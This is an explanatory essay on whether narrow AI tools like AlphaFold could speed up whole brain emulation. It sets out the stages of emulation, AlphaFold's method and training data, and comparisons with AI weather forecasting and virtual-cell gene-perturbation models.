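# AlphaFold as a Model for Speeding Up Whole Brain Emulation with Narrow AI

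## What brain emulation requires and where narrow AI could help

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that produces the same outputs as a brain by going through the same internal steps. Nobody has managed it for any animal, even a worm with about 300 nerve cells. The field takes its terms from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the fullest survey since then. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even if you include the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

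Narrow AI means a system trained for one well-defined task, with no ability to pursue goals outside it. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding those shapes by experiment had been a bottleneck. Brain emulation has bottlenecks too, and some of them seem, at first glance, like problems a similar program could help solve.

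### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells through fine branches and sends its own signal out along a thin fibre, the axon. Most neurons signal in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike either happens or does not; what varies is how often a cell spikes and when. (Many of the worm's neurons are an exception, and their voltage rises and falls by degrees.)

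An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the first cell releases chemicals that make the second more or less likely to spike. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, but it gives only rough clues about how strongly each synapse acts. It also leaves out hormones and neuropeptides, signalling molecules that spread between cells and change how they respond, sometimes for hours.

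### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs but may not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write new entries in a convincing voice. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same text.

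Nobody yet knows what level of detail a faithful emulation needs. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single unit with a threshold, divide it into compartments, or track the individual channels in its membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiment can settle which level is enough. They also classify a model's type separately from its quality, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still make poor predictions about the brain it models. They require a "whole brain" emulation to include at least 90% of the neurons.

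Other sources use these terms more loosely. In a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, the survey's project lead Maximilian Schons calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. But he rejects that label in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), because their architecture differs from the brain's. By the definitions above, a language model is at most a simulation.

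### The stages of emulation

The 2025 survey divides the work into three capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and running a model that can act through a body. Dividing the work further into seven stages makes it easier to see what software could speed up. Mapping the structure destroys the brain, so researchers who want both activity and wiring data from the same animal have to record the activity first.

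1. Recording activity. A living animal goes in, and a record of which neurons were active from moment to moment comes out. Electrodes catch single spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging, which relies on a fluorescent signal that follows the spikes slowly and indirectly, reaches about a million cells in a mouse. No laboratory has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single spikes resolved.

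2. Scanning tissue. The input is a dead brain, which researchers fix with chemicals and usually cut into slices some tens of nanometres thick. The output is a stack of images. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so each point in the image should cover only 10 to 20 nanometres. At the finer end of that range a single mouse brain fills about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

3. Tracing neurons. Images go in and a connectome comes out. Software does the segmentation, labelling which points in the 3D image belong to the same neuron. People then proofread its work, looking for splits (one neuron cut in two) and merges (two neurons joined).

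4. Identifying molecules. Researchers start with tissue in which dyes or antibodies have stuck to particular proteins, and end with a label for each cell and synapse: which chemical it releases, which receptors it carries. Electron microscopes, the standard instrument for scanning, give greyscale images with very little of this information. A modeller who lacks it has to guess how strongly a synapse acts, and sometimes whether it excites or inhibits.

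5. Fitting a working model. Wiring, molecular labels and recordings go in, and out comes a set of equations with the numbers filled in, ready to run. By Schons's count, even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers. Watching a brain does not pin them down, because different settings can produce the same activity. Hence the interest in perturbation, which means silencing or exciting a chosen neuron and measuring what changes elsewhere.

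6. Adding plasticity. Measurements of how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear become rules by which the model rewires itself as it runs. Without such rules the model stays frozen at the moment of the scan and cannot learn. Some of these changes take minutes in a real brain, others weeks.

7. Checking the result. The running model goes in, along with data that the modellers held back, and a score comes out. The score might measure how well the model predicts neural activity, how it behaves in a simulated body, or how it responds to a perturbation. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a pass.

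### Five animals and a shortage of data

Most of the work is on five species, and success in one does not carry over to the next, mainly because they differ so much. The figures below come from the 2025 survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Whole nervous system, in several individuals |
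| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, mostly not proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 100 neurons proofread |

A mouse has roughly 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, reports about 50 million synapses in the fly connectome.

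Modellers of small animals have enough computing power, but they lack the measurements they need to set the numbers in their equations. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has. There is still no good model of the worm. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that cannot move.

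Simulations the size of a human brain face the same shortage of data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 120 times slower than real time. The model had the right number of neurons, but its wiring was extrapolated from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for the Chinese supercomputer LineShine at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the estimates for a human brain, but more computing power does not correct guesses about which neurons connect to each other.

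Memory and the speed of the links between processors still limit mammal-sized models. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's models as "severely data-constrained", and the survey's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Recordings of neural activity and maps of wiring from the same individual, which would show modellers how wiring gives rise to activity, are especially scarce.

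### Where a narrow tool could fit

If data is the main limit, narrow AI should help most with tasks that produce data, rather than those that only use it. Tracing neurons is the clearest example. The scans exist, but people take a very long time to turn them into connectomes, and software can do more and more of that work. Each neuron that a proofreader corrects also becomes a training example for the next version of the software.

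Narrow AI is less suited to fitting a model. A program that learned to estimate the model's parameters would need examples with known correct values, and nobody has those for every neuron of any brain. Recording and scanning are also harder for AI to help with, because they consist largely of handling tissue. Software can align slices, clean up images and compress files, but animals still have to grow and chemicals still have to soak in. Schons describes the time these steps take as "dictated by chemistry and physics rather than compute power".

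Predicting how neurons behave from their structure is the task most like AlphaFold's, and also the most speculative. Light scatters in brain tissue, so no existing or easily foreseeable method can record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure all of these, and then apply the results to larger brains, where only the structure is available. Such a program would predict function from structure, much as AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. An experiment on slices of mouse cortex provides early evidence for this approach, having found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. However, that is only one property of one type of connection, and a working model needs many more.

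### Why the order of arrival matters

Part of the interest in brain emulation comes from people who worry about general AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work that humans do. Some of them would like emulation to arrive first. One hope is that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sets out to test this hope by examining when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether it would make a difference. Schons was similarly motivated at first, thinking that AI models with something of human thought built into them might act more in line with human values. He is now less sure, given how fast AI has moved, while a human emulation probably remains decades away.

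For anyone who wants emulation to come before general AI, the choice of tool matters as much as the speed. Using a general AI agent to speed up emulation would mean building general AI first. A program that can only trace neurons avoids this problem, but it ties emulation to the progress of AI more closely than some forecasts assume. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a route to general AI that is independent of advances in machine learning. That was a fair description when people traced neurons by hand, but it fits less well now that trained networks do most of the tracing.

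Narrow tools might bring emulation closer by removing its bottlenecks, as AlphaFold did for protein structure. An encouraging example is PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that only traces neurons and cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. If more stages of emulation turn out to be prediction tasks with enough solved examples, similar programs could speed up the work without anyone building a general agent.

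Sceptics of the AlphaFold comparison can answer that protein structure was an unusually well-prepared problem, with a large public archive of solved cases and a regular blind test, and that most stages of emulation have neither. Schons expects AI to speed up some stages enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that each depend on the one before.

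## AlphaFold: how it works and what made the problem solvable

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a compact three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or "residue". AlphaFold takes this string as input and outputs a position in space for every atom except the hydrogens.

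DeepMind has built three main versions of AlphaFold. AlphaFold 1 appeared in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles drugs, DNA and other molecules that proteins bind. "AlphaFold" without a number usually refers to the 2020 version, which solved the problem.

### Why brute force fails

In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's sequence should be enough to determine its structure, because the chain settles into whichever arrangement has the lowest free energy (roughly, the most stable one). A computer could in principle find that arrangement by checking every possible one, but this would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020), cites Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Real proteins still fold, some of them in milliseconds, because they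 don't search at random. The free energy falls as the chain folds, and this guides it towards the final shape.

A simulation could try to follow the same downhill path atom by atom. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call this approach "theoretically very appealing" but very hard to carry out even for moderate-sized proteins. It takes too much computation, and nobody has a model of the physics that is accurate enough.

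The prediction method that did work before AlphaFold used the solved structure of a related protein as a template. As a rule of thumb, about 25 to 30% of the amino acids had to match, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (Outeiral, 2026). Without a template, the only reliable option was to determine the structure in the laboratory. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, estimates that one structure typically takes about a year and perhaps $100,000 in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026).

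### Clues from related sequences

AlphaFold first looks up the protein's relatives. Living things share ancestors, so a human protein often has relatives in mice, yeast and bacteria, with some of the amino acids changed. Standard search programs find these sequences in databases of billions and stack them in rows, so that each column holds the matching position from every relative. Biologists call the stack a multiple sequence alignment.

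The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose residues 12 and 87 have opposite charges and touch in the folded protein. A mutation that flips the charge at 12 weakens the fold unless the charge at 87 flips too. Over many generations, their columns in the alignment change together, even though the residues are 75 places apart in the chain. A program that finds such pairs can infer where the chain folds back on itself.

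Researchers proposed using this signal in 1994, but for a long time they could do little with it because it mixed direct contacts with indirect correlations. If amino acid A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2010, statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once began to separate the two.

AlphaFold still relies on the signal in the alignment. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and barely improves beyond 100. They suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but can then refine that shape without much more help.

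### Inside the network

The network keeps two tables of numbers. The first, the sequence representation, has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The second, the pair representation, has a row and a column for each residue, so the cell at (12, 87) describes how residues 12 and 87 relate, including how far apart they probably are.

A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables. To update cell (12, 87) of the pair table, a block combines the entries in columns 12 and 87 of the sequence table, row by row, and adds up the results. This is much like computing a correlation, except that the network learns in training what to correlate. The pair table in turn affects which residues the network compares within each sequence, so an early prediction of a contact changes how the network processes the alignment.

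Other updates push the pair table towards distances that could exist in real space. If residue 12 is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from residue 87, and 87 is 5 ångströms from 140, then 12 and 140 can't be more than 10 apart. The blocks therefore work on triangles of residues and adjust each side using the other two.

The structure module then converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them over eight rounds. It doesn't have to keep them linked in a chain as it does this, so it can improve every part of the protein at once without dragging neighbouring parts along. A penalty late in training discourages broken links, and a conventional physics program repairs the ones that remain. The repairs make the structure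 chemically plausible but no more accurate.

Finally, the whole network runs again with its own output as extra input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted structure changes along the way, they trained a separate structure module for every block, which gave them 192 snapshots over four passes. The network found the final shape of the protein LmrP within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging parts of ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, almost to the end.

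### Training and confidence

Training needs a number for how wrong each prediction is. AlphaFold's main one is the frame-aligned point error. Take a residue k and overlay the predicted and true structures so that this one residue matches exactly, in both position and orientation. Then measure how far each atom i is from where it should be:

d(k, i) = | Rₖᵀ(xᵢ − tₖ) − R′ₖᵀ(x′ᵢ − t′ₖ) |

Here tₖ is the residue's position, Rₖ is its orientation written as a rotation (the superscript T reverses the rotation), and xᵢ is the atom's position. Primes mark the true structure. The loss is the average of this value over every pair of residue and atom, with large values capped before averaging.

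If AlphaFold gets both halves of a protein right but bends the hinge between them the wrong way, overlaying the predicted and true structures at a residue in the left half lines up every atom in that half. The network gets credit for those atoms, and the cap keeps the misplaced right half from dominating the score. The measure also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, which distances between atoms can't do.

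The training examples were structures released by 30 April 2018. The team improved accuracy considerably by also using sequences whose structures nobody had solved. They ran a trained network on about 356,000 of these sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of its examples drawn from these predictions and 25% from real structures. They also cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments so that the new network couldn't easily reproduce the old one's predictions.

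*The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (Listgarten, 2024) argues that the new information here came from the sequences, which were real even though the structures were predictions. A model trained only on its own output would gain no new information.

AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances around that residue will agree with experiment, and the network learns to produce it by predicting its own accuracy during training. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76, so biologists can use pLDDT to judge which parts of a prediction to trust.

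### The Protein Data Bank

The structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 136,160 entries at the end of 2017 and 147,329 a year later, so the archive held about 140,000 at AlphaFold's training cut-off. The 170,000 in DeepMind's announcement was the archive's size in 2020. PDBj (2026), the archive's Japanese site, listed 253,091 entries as of 6 May 2026.

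The archive's standards matter as much as its size. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* describes how the partner organisations that run the archive put every deposit through the same validation, and how expert curators check each one. Entries come in standard file formats, and anyone can use them for any purpose. A machine-learning team could download the whole collection and start training without negotiating with thousands of laboratories or reconciling their file formats.

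Listgarten quotes an estimate that replacing the archive would cost about $20 billion. This is plausible, since the roughly 200,000 structures available in 2022 would cost the same at Jumper's figure of $100,000 each. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* gives a lower estimate of $15 billion, and *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) estimated $1–10 billion when the archive held nearly 90,000 structures. Outeiral estimates that the computing for AlphaFold 2's training would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, excluding salaries and failed experiments. At $20 billion, the data cost about 250,000 times as much as the final training run.

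### CASP and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting structures, but their methods did badly on real problems. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the modellers already knew the answer. In 1994 John Moult and others set up a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to rule this out.

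CASP takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just solved a protein structure, or are about to, withhold it and give the organisers only the sequence. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental structures, without knowing which team each group number belongs to. The 2020 round drew 97 research groups, and Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, thank 39 experimental groups for supplying the targets. A field that produced no new solved cases could not run such a contest.

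The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the true one and compare the position of one carbon atom in each residue. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then average the four percentages. If a prediction for a protein of 100 residues places 60 of these atoms within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, it scores (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

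Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the scores: around 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Moult treats about 90 as competitive with experiment, since experimental structures contain errors too.

Predictions for the hardest proteins in the first contest were essentially random. After early gains, progress largely stalled from about 2002 to 2016. In 2018, when AlphaFold 1 and other entries used deep learning, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

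The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unnamed team was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group had an unusually strong test in a membrane protein whose structure they had been unable to determine from their X-ray data for almost a decade, so nobody could have copied the answer. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they solved the structure readily.

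### Five conditions

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, listed three criteria for a problem that suits AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function (a measure to optimise against), and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. A computer can simulate the board game Go perfectly by following its rules, so DeepMind's program could learn by playing against itself. No simulator of proteins was good enough, so the data had to come from experiments.

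The five conditions below extend Hassabis's criteria. They keep the data and the measure, but require the examples to be independent and the score to come from unseen cases. They also add three conditions that his list doesn't state. They omit the size of the search space, because it explains why brute force fails but gives no reason to expect learning to succeed.

1. A fixed input and output. Every protein gives the same kind of problem, a string of letters in and a set of coordinates out. The task hardly changed in the decades before AlphaFold, so results from different years and different teams were comparable.

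2. Many independent solved examples. The PDB had about 140,000 structures by the cut-off, though many were near-duplicates. A hundred structures of almost the same protein teach a network little more than one does, so Jumper and colleagues grouped similar sequences and sampled less often from each member of a crowded group. An accurate simulator could meet this condition too, by generating as many examples as anyone wanted.

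3. An agreed score on unseen cases. CASP supplied both the score and the unseen proteins. It also gave DeepMind a way to prove its result to specialists who had every reason to doubt a newcomer.

4. An answer recoverable from the input, because nature is regular. Anfinsen's argument covers most of this: the same sequence usually folds into the same shape. Evolution adds a second regularity, the paired mutations. There are exceptions. One of AlphaFold's worst results in 2020 was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends heavily on the neighbouring pieces, and the contestants had no information about those.

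5. A result useful on its own. A single predicted structure helps whoever studies that protein, even if the rest of biology stands still. Demand was plentiful, too. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins.

The usefulness of individual protein structures helps explain where AlphaFold's training examples came from, though it doesn't make the problem easier for a network. Biologists mostly determined the structures of proteins that mattered to their own research, and the archive grew for decades before anyone could train AlphaFold on it. If a field's partial results interested nobody, it would have to pay for data collected specifically for training.

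Other lists overlap with this one. Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on funding science, credits AlphaFold's success to a formally defined task, a public dataset, a measure of success and a leaderboard. It also reports biologist Erika DeBenedictis's suggestion that researchers should be able to generate new data on demand. Listgarten credits a well-defined problem, enough data and a way to check the answers. She also suggests that protein structure was arguably the only challenge in biology, perhaps in all of science, that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. Her judgement was about the early 2020s, but it supports the sceptics who call protein structure an unusually well-prepared problem.

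### Data or method

DeepMind's rivals in 2020 had access to the same public archive, so data alone can't explain why it won. Earlier work on paired mutations supports the same conclusion. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that accuracy at predicting which distant residues touch stayed at about 20% from 2000 to 2014, despite many new sequences. Better statistics raised it to just under 50% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to around 70% in 2018.

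TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025) summarises a 2025 talk in which Jumper described an outside group's test that indicates how much the method contributed. The group trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the available data, and the model did at least as well as AlphaFold 1 trained on all of it. *John Jumper: AlphaFold and the Future of Science* (2025) quotes Jumper as saying that research "was worth 100-fold" of the data.

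One per cent of the archive is about 1,400 structures, a number small enough that it could encourage any field with few examples. But the comparison is with AlphaFold 1, whose predictions for hard proteins mostly had the right overall fold and the wrong details, so it doesn't show that 1,400 structures would have been enough for a score of 92. AlphaFold also relied on more than solved structures, since its alignments drew on databases of billions of sequences.

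No single invention accounts for the improvement. Equivariance, a built-in guarantee that rotating a protein rotates the prediction with it, contributed roughly 2.5 out of 30 GDT points in tests that removed it, according to the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's interview. Early commentators had emphasised this feature. In a slide from *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) answers the question of which parts mattered with "All of it". Organisation may also have helped. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but divided among competing groups.

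After DeepMind published the method, others could repeat the result with public data. *OpenProteinSet* describes a retrained copy that averaged 73.8 on proteins from the 2022 contest, against 74.6 for the original. These are averages for a single model, so they aren't comparable with the 2020 median. However, the retraining used DeepMind's trained network for one step, predicting structures for the unsolved sequences.

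Later developments strengthen the case for data. Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that progress has slowed since then despite billions of dollars of investment. He blames the reliance on paired mutations more than the size of the archive, because a drug molecule has no evolutionary relatives to compare. In one test he cites, researchers digitally removed the side chains that hold the molecule ATP in a protein's pocket, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP in the same place. He proposes teaching the models physics and collecting data that fills the gaps.

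A better method let AlphaFold learn much more from the available protein structures, but it still needed them. For brain emulation, the data is more worrying than the method. Network designs move easily from one field to another, as AlphaFold's use of ideas from language models shows, but a $20 billion archive of protein structures can't substitute for recordings of neurons.

### What AlphaFold does not predict

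AlphaFold predicts the static structure most likely to appear in the PDB. Proteins in a living cell bend, switch between shapes and respond to whatever they touch. Some have two very different stable folds. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's successes on these proteins largely to structures memorised in training, so those successes are poor evidence that it can predict the switch in a new protein.

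AlphaFold also doesn't predict the folding pathway, the order in which a chain reaches its final shape. The snapshots from inside the network show successive guesses at the structure, not stages of real folding. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reject the old argument that a protein needs a specific pathway written into its sequence, and point out that many artificial proteins fold well although their designers never planned one. Outeiral replies that how a chain folds is a separate question with large consequences for basic and applied science, and that AlphaFold hasn't answered it. Both points seem right. A program can predict the final shape without the pathway, but a biologist who wants to know the pathway still has to find it some other way.

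Outeiral sees no real progress on predicting the range of shapes a protein moves through, and suggests that the cause may be a lack of good tests with reference data more than the methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the same shortage for proteins with no fixed shape. So even for the molecules AlphaFold handles best, predicting motion from structure lacks the archive and the blind test that made predicting structure tractable. Brain emulation must similarly get from a static wiring map to activity that changes from moment to moment.

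## Repeating the pattern in weather forecasting and cell biology

Trained networks have changed weather forecasting as well. By 2026 a DeepMind model was predicting hurricane paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Cell biologists have also trained networks to predict how a cell responds when researchers switch off one of its genes, but for years these networks often did no better than a simple average. Both fields had enormous amounts of data, so comparing them helps show which of the five conditions matter.

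### Learning from past weather

A conventional forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. More computing power makes it more accurate, but *GraphCast* (2022) points out that records of past weather can't directly improve the underlying model. The paper introduces a DeepMind network, also called GraphCast, that learns from those records instead.

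Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites measure different things at different places and times, and they leave large gaps. Meteorologists combine these records through reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a uniform grid. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reanalysis made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes the procedure. A physics model makes a short forecast from the previous estimate of the atmosphere, and the system blends this forecast with 12 hours of observations to get the next estimate. Where nobody took a measurement, the physics model supplies a plausible value.

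GraphCast was trained on weather data from 1979 to 2017. Its grid has about a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it tracks 227 quantities, five at the surface and six at each of 37 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, geopotential (a measure of height) and three components of wind. It uses two snapshots of the atmosphere taken six hours apart to predict the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps and less than a minute to compute.

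Training reduces the mean squared error, which is the average of (predicted − actual)² over the grid. If a storm is equally likely to turn left or right, the forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore a weak, blurred storm down the middle, where the real storm won't go. Newer models avoid this by producing many separate forecasts. DeepMind's experimental WeatherNext 3 makes 64 at a time, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

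### How forecasters check the results

Anyone who predicts Saturday's weather on Monday can check the answer on Saturday. Weather services measure the weather anyway, so nobody has to withhold results or organise a contest like CASP. GraphCast significantly outperformed the most accurate conventional single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 targets.

Such checks often treat reanalysis as the correct answer, so they partly measure how well a network imitates ERA5. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), which presents GraphCast forecasts covering 45 years, cautions that they reproduce ERA5's climate and can't replace an independent climate model. ERA5 also contains errors, and researchers found one in its temperatures two metres above the ground by comparing them with GraphCast's.

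Hurricanes are a more independent test because aircraft and satellites can locate a storm's centre. *Nature* published DeepMind's cyclone model in August 2026, and the company released it for anyone to use. Washenko (2026) reported in *Google open-sources an AI model* that it forecasts a storm's track and intensity up to 15 days ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning.

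*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center began using the DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. Lowry gives scores for the 2026 season up to early September, using data shared by a former branch chief at the center. The model predicted tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the center's own track forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, even though the center's forecasters can consult the model before issuing theirs. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the center's.

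In October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but the model also did better than conventional models on average over the season.

### What a virtual cell would predict

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron use different ones. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so researchers can measure the activity of about 20,000 genes by counting RNA molecules. They can also turn down a chosen gene with CRISPR interference, which blocks the copying. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers turn down different genes in different cells, then sequence each cell's RNA to see how the activity of other genes changed.

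A virtual cell, as the field's contests use the term, is a program that predicts the result of this experiment. It takes the gene activity of untreated cells and the name of a gene to turn down, and outputs the activity of every gene afterwards. Experiments alone can't test every combination of genes, since 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, and each pair may act differently in each type of cell. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* notes that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, and suggests that a good virtual cell could help researchers find better ones.

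Several teams tried to build such programs as foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They pretrained a network on data from millions of cells, most of them untreated, hoping it would learn how genes relate to one another. Then they fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of perturbation experiments.

### Deep models against simple arithmetic

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from experiments that activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. They repeated the test with five random splits.

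The baseline to beat was addition:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the measured gene activities after activating gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a third gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after activating A, and 5.5 after activating B. The baseline predicts an activity of 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5 after activating both. It uses no data from paired activations, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error across the 1,000 most active genes.

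Adding up two genes' separate effects can't predict the cases where the genes together do something those effects don't suggest, and a biologist would want a model mainly for these cases. The experiments contained 5,035 of them out of a possible 124,000, but none of the deep models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models each gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had activated.

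A second test asked for the effects of turning down genes that the models had never seen perturbed. No deep model consistently beat the average response in the training data, or a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G contains ten numbers describing each measured gene, and P contains ten describing each perturbed gene. W is a fitted table that links G and P, and b is the average response.

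One version of this linear model, whose P came from perturbation experiments in a different cell line, did consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on perturbation data helped more than pretraining on collections of ordinary cells, which added little. The foundation models may therefore have performed poorly more because of their training data than their network design, since even millions of measurements of undisturbed cells contain few clues about how cells respond to perturbations.

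The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which some developers leave out of their training data because they have many mutations. But the team asked the models' developers to check its code, and other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, beat leading deep models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported similar results on four more datasets.

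### The argument over metrics

*Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets, and it suggests a reason. Perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in similar ways, whichever gene the experimenters chose. A model can therefore score well by learning only this shared difference, without learning anything about any particular gene.

So the deep models might look worse than they are because the tests use the wrong measure. *PerturBench* (2024) criticised several comparisons, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for measuring only squared error. In the published version, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used other measures, including the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and got the same overall result.

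Later critics went further and proposed weighting each gene by how strongly the perturbation affects it, as Palla describes in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. Most genes hardly respond to most perturbations, so predicting the average is nearly right for almost every gene and earns a good unweighted score. Weighting removes that advantage. They also proposed a positive control, made by resampling cells from the experiment the model has to predict, which indicates the best score possible given the noise.

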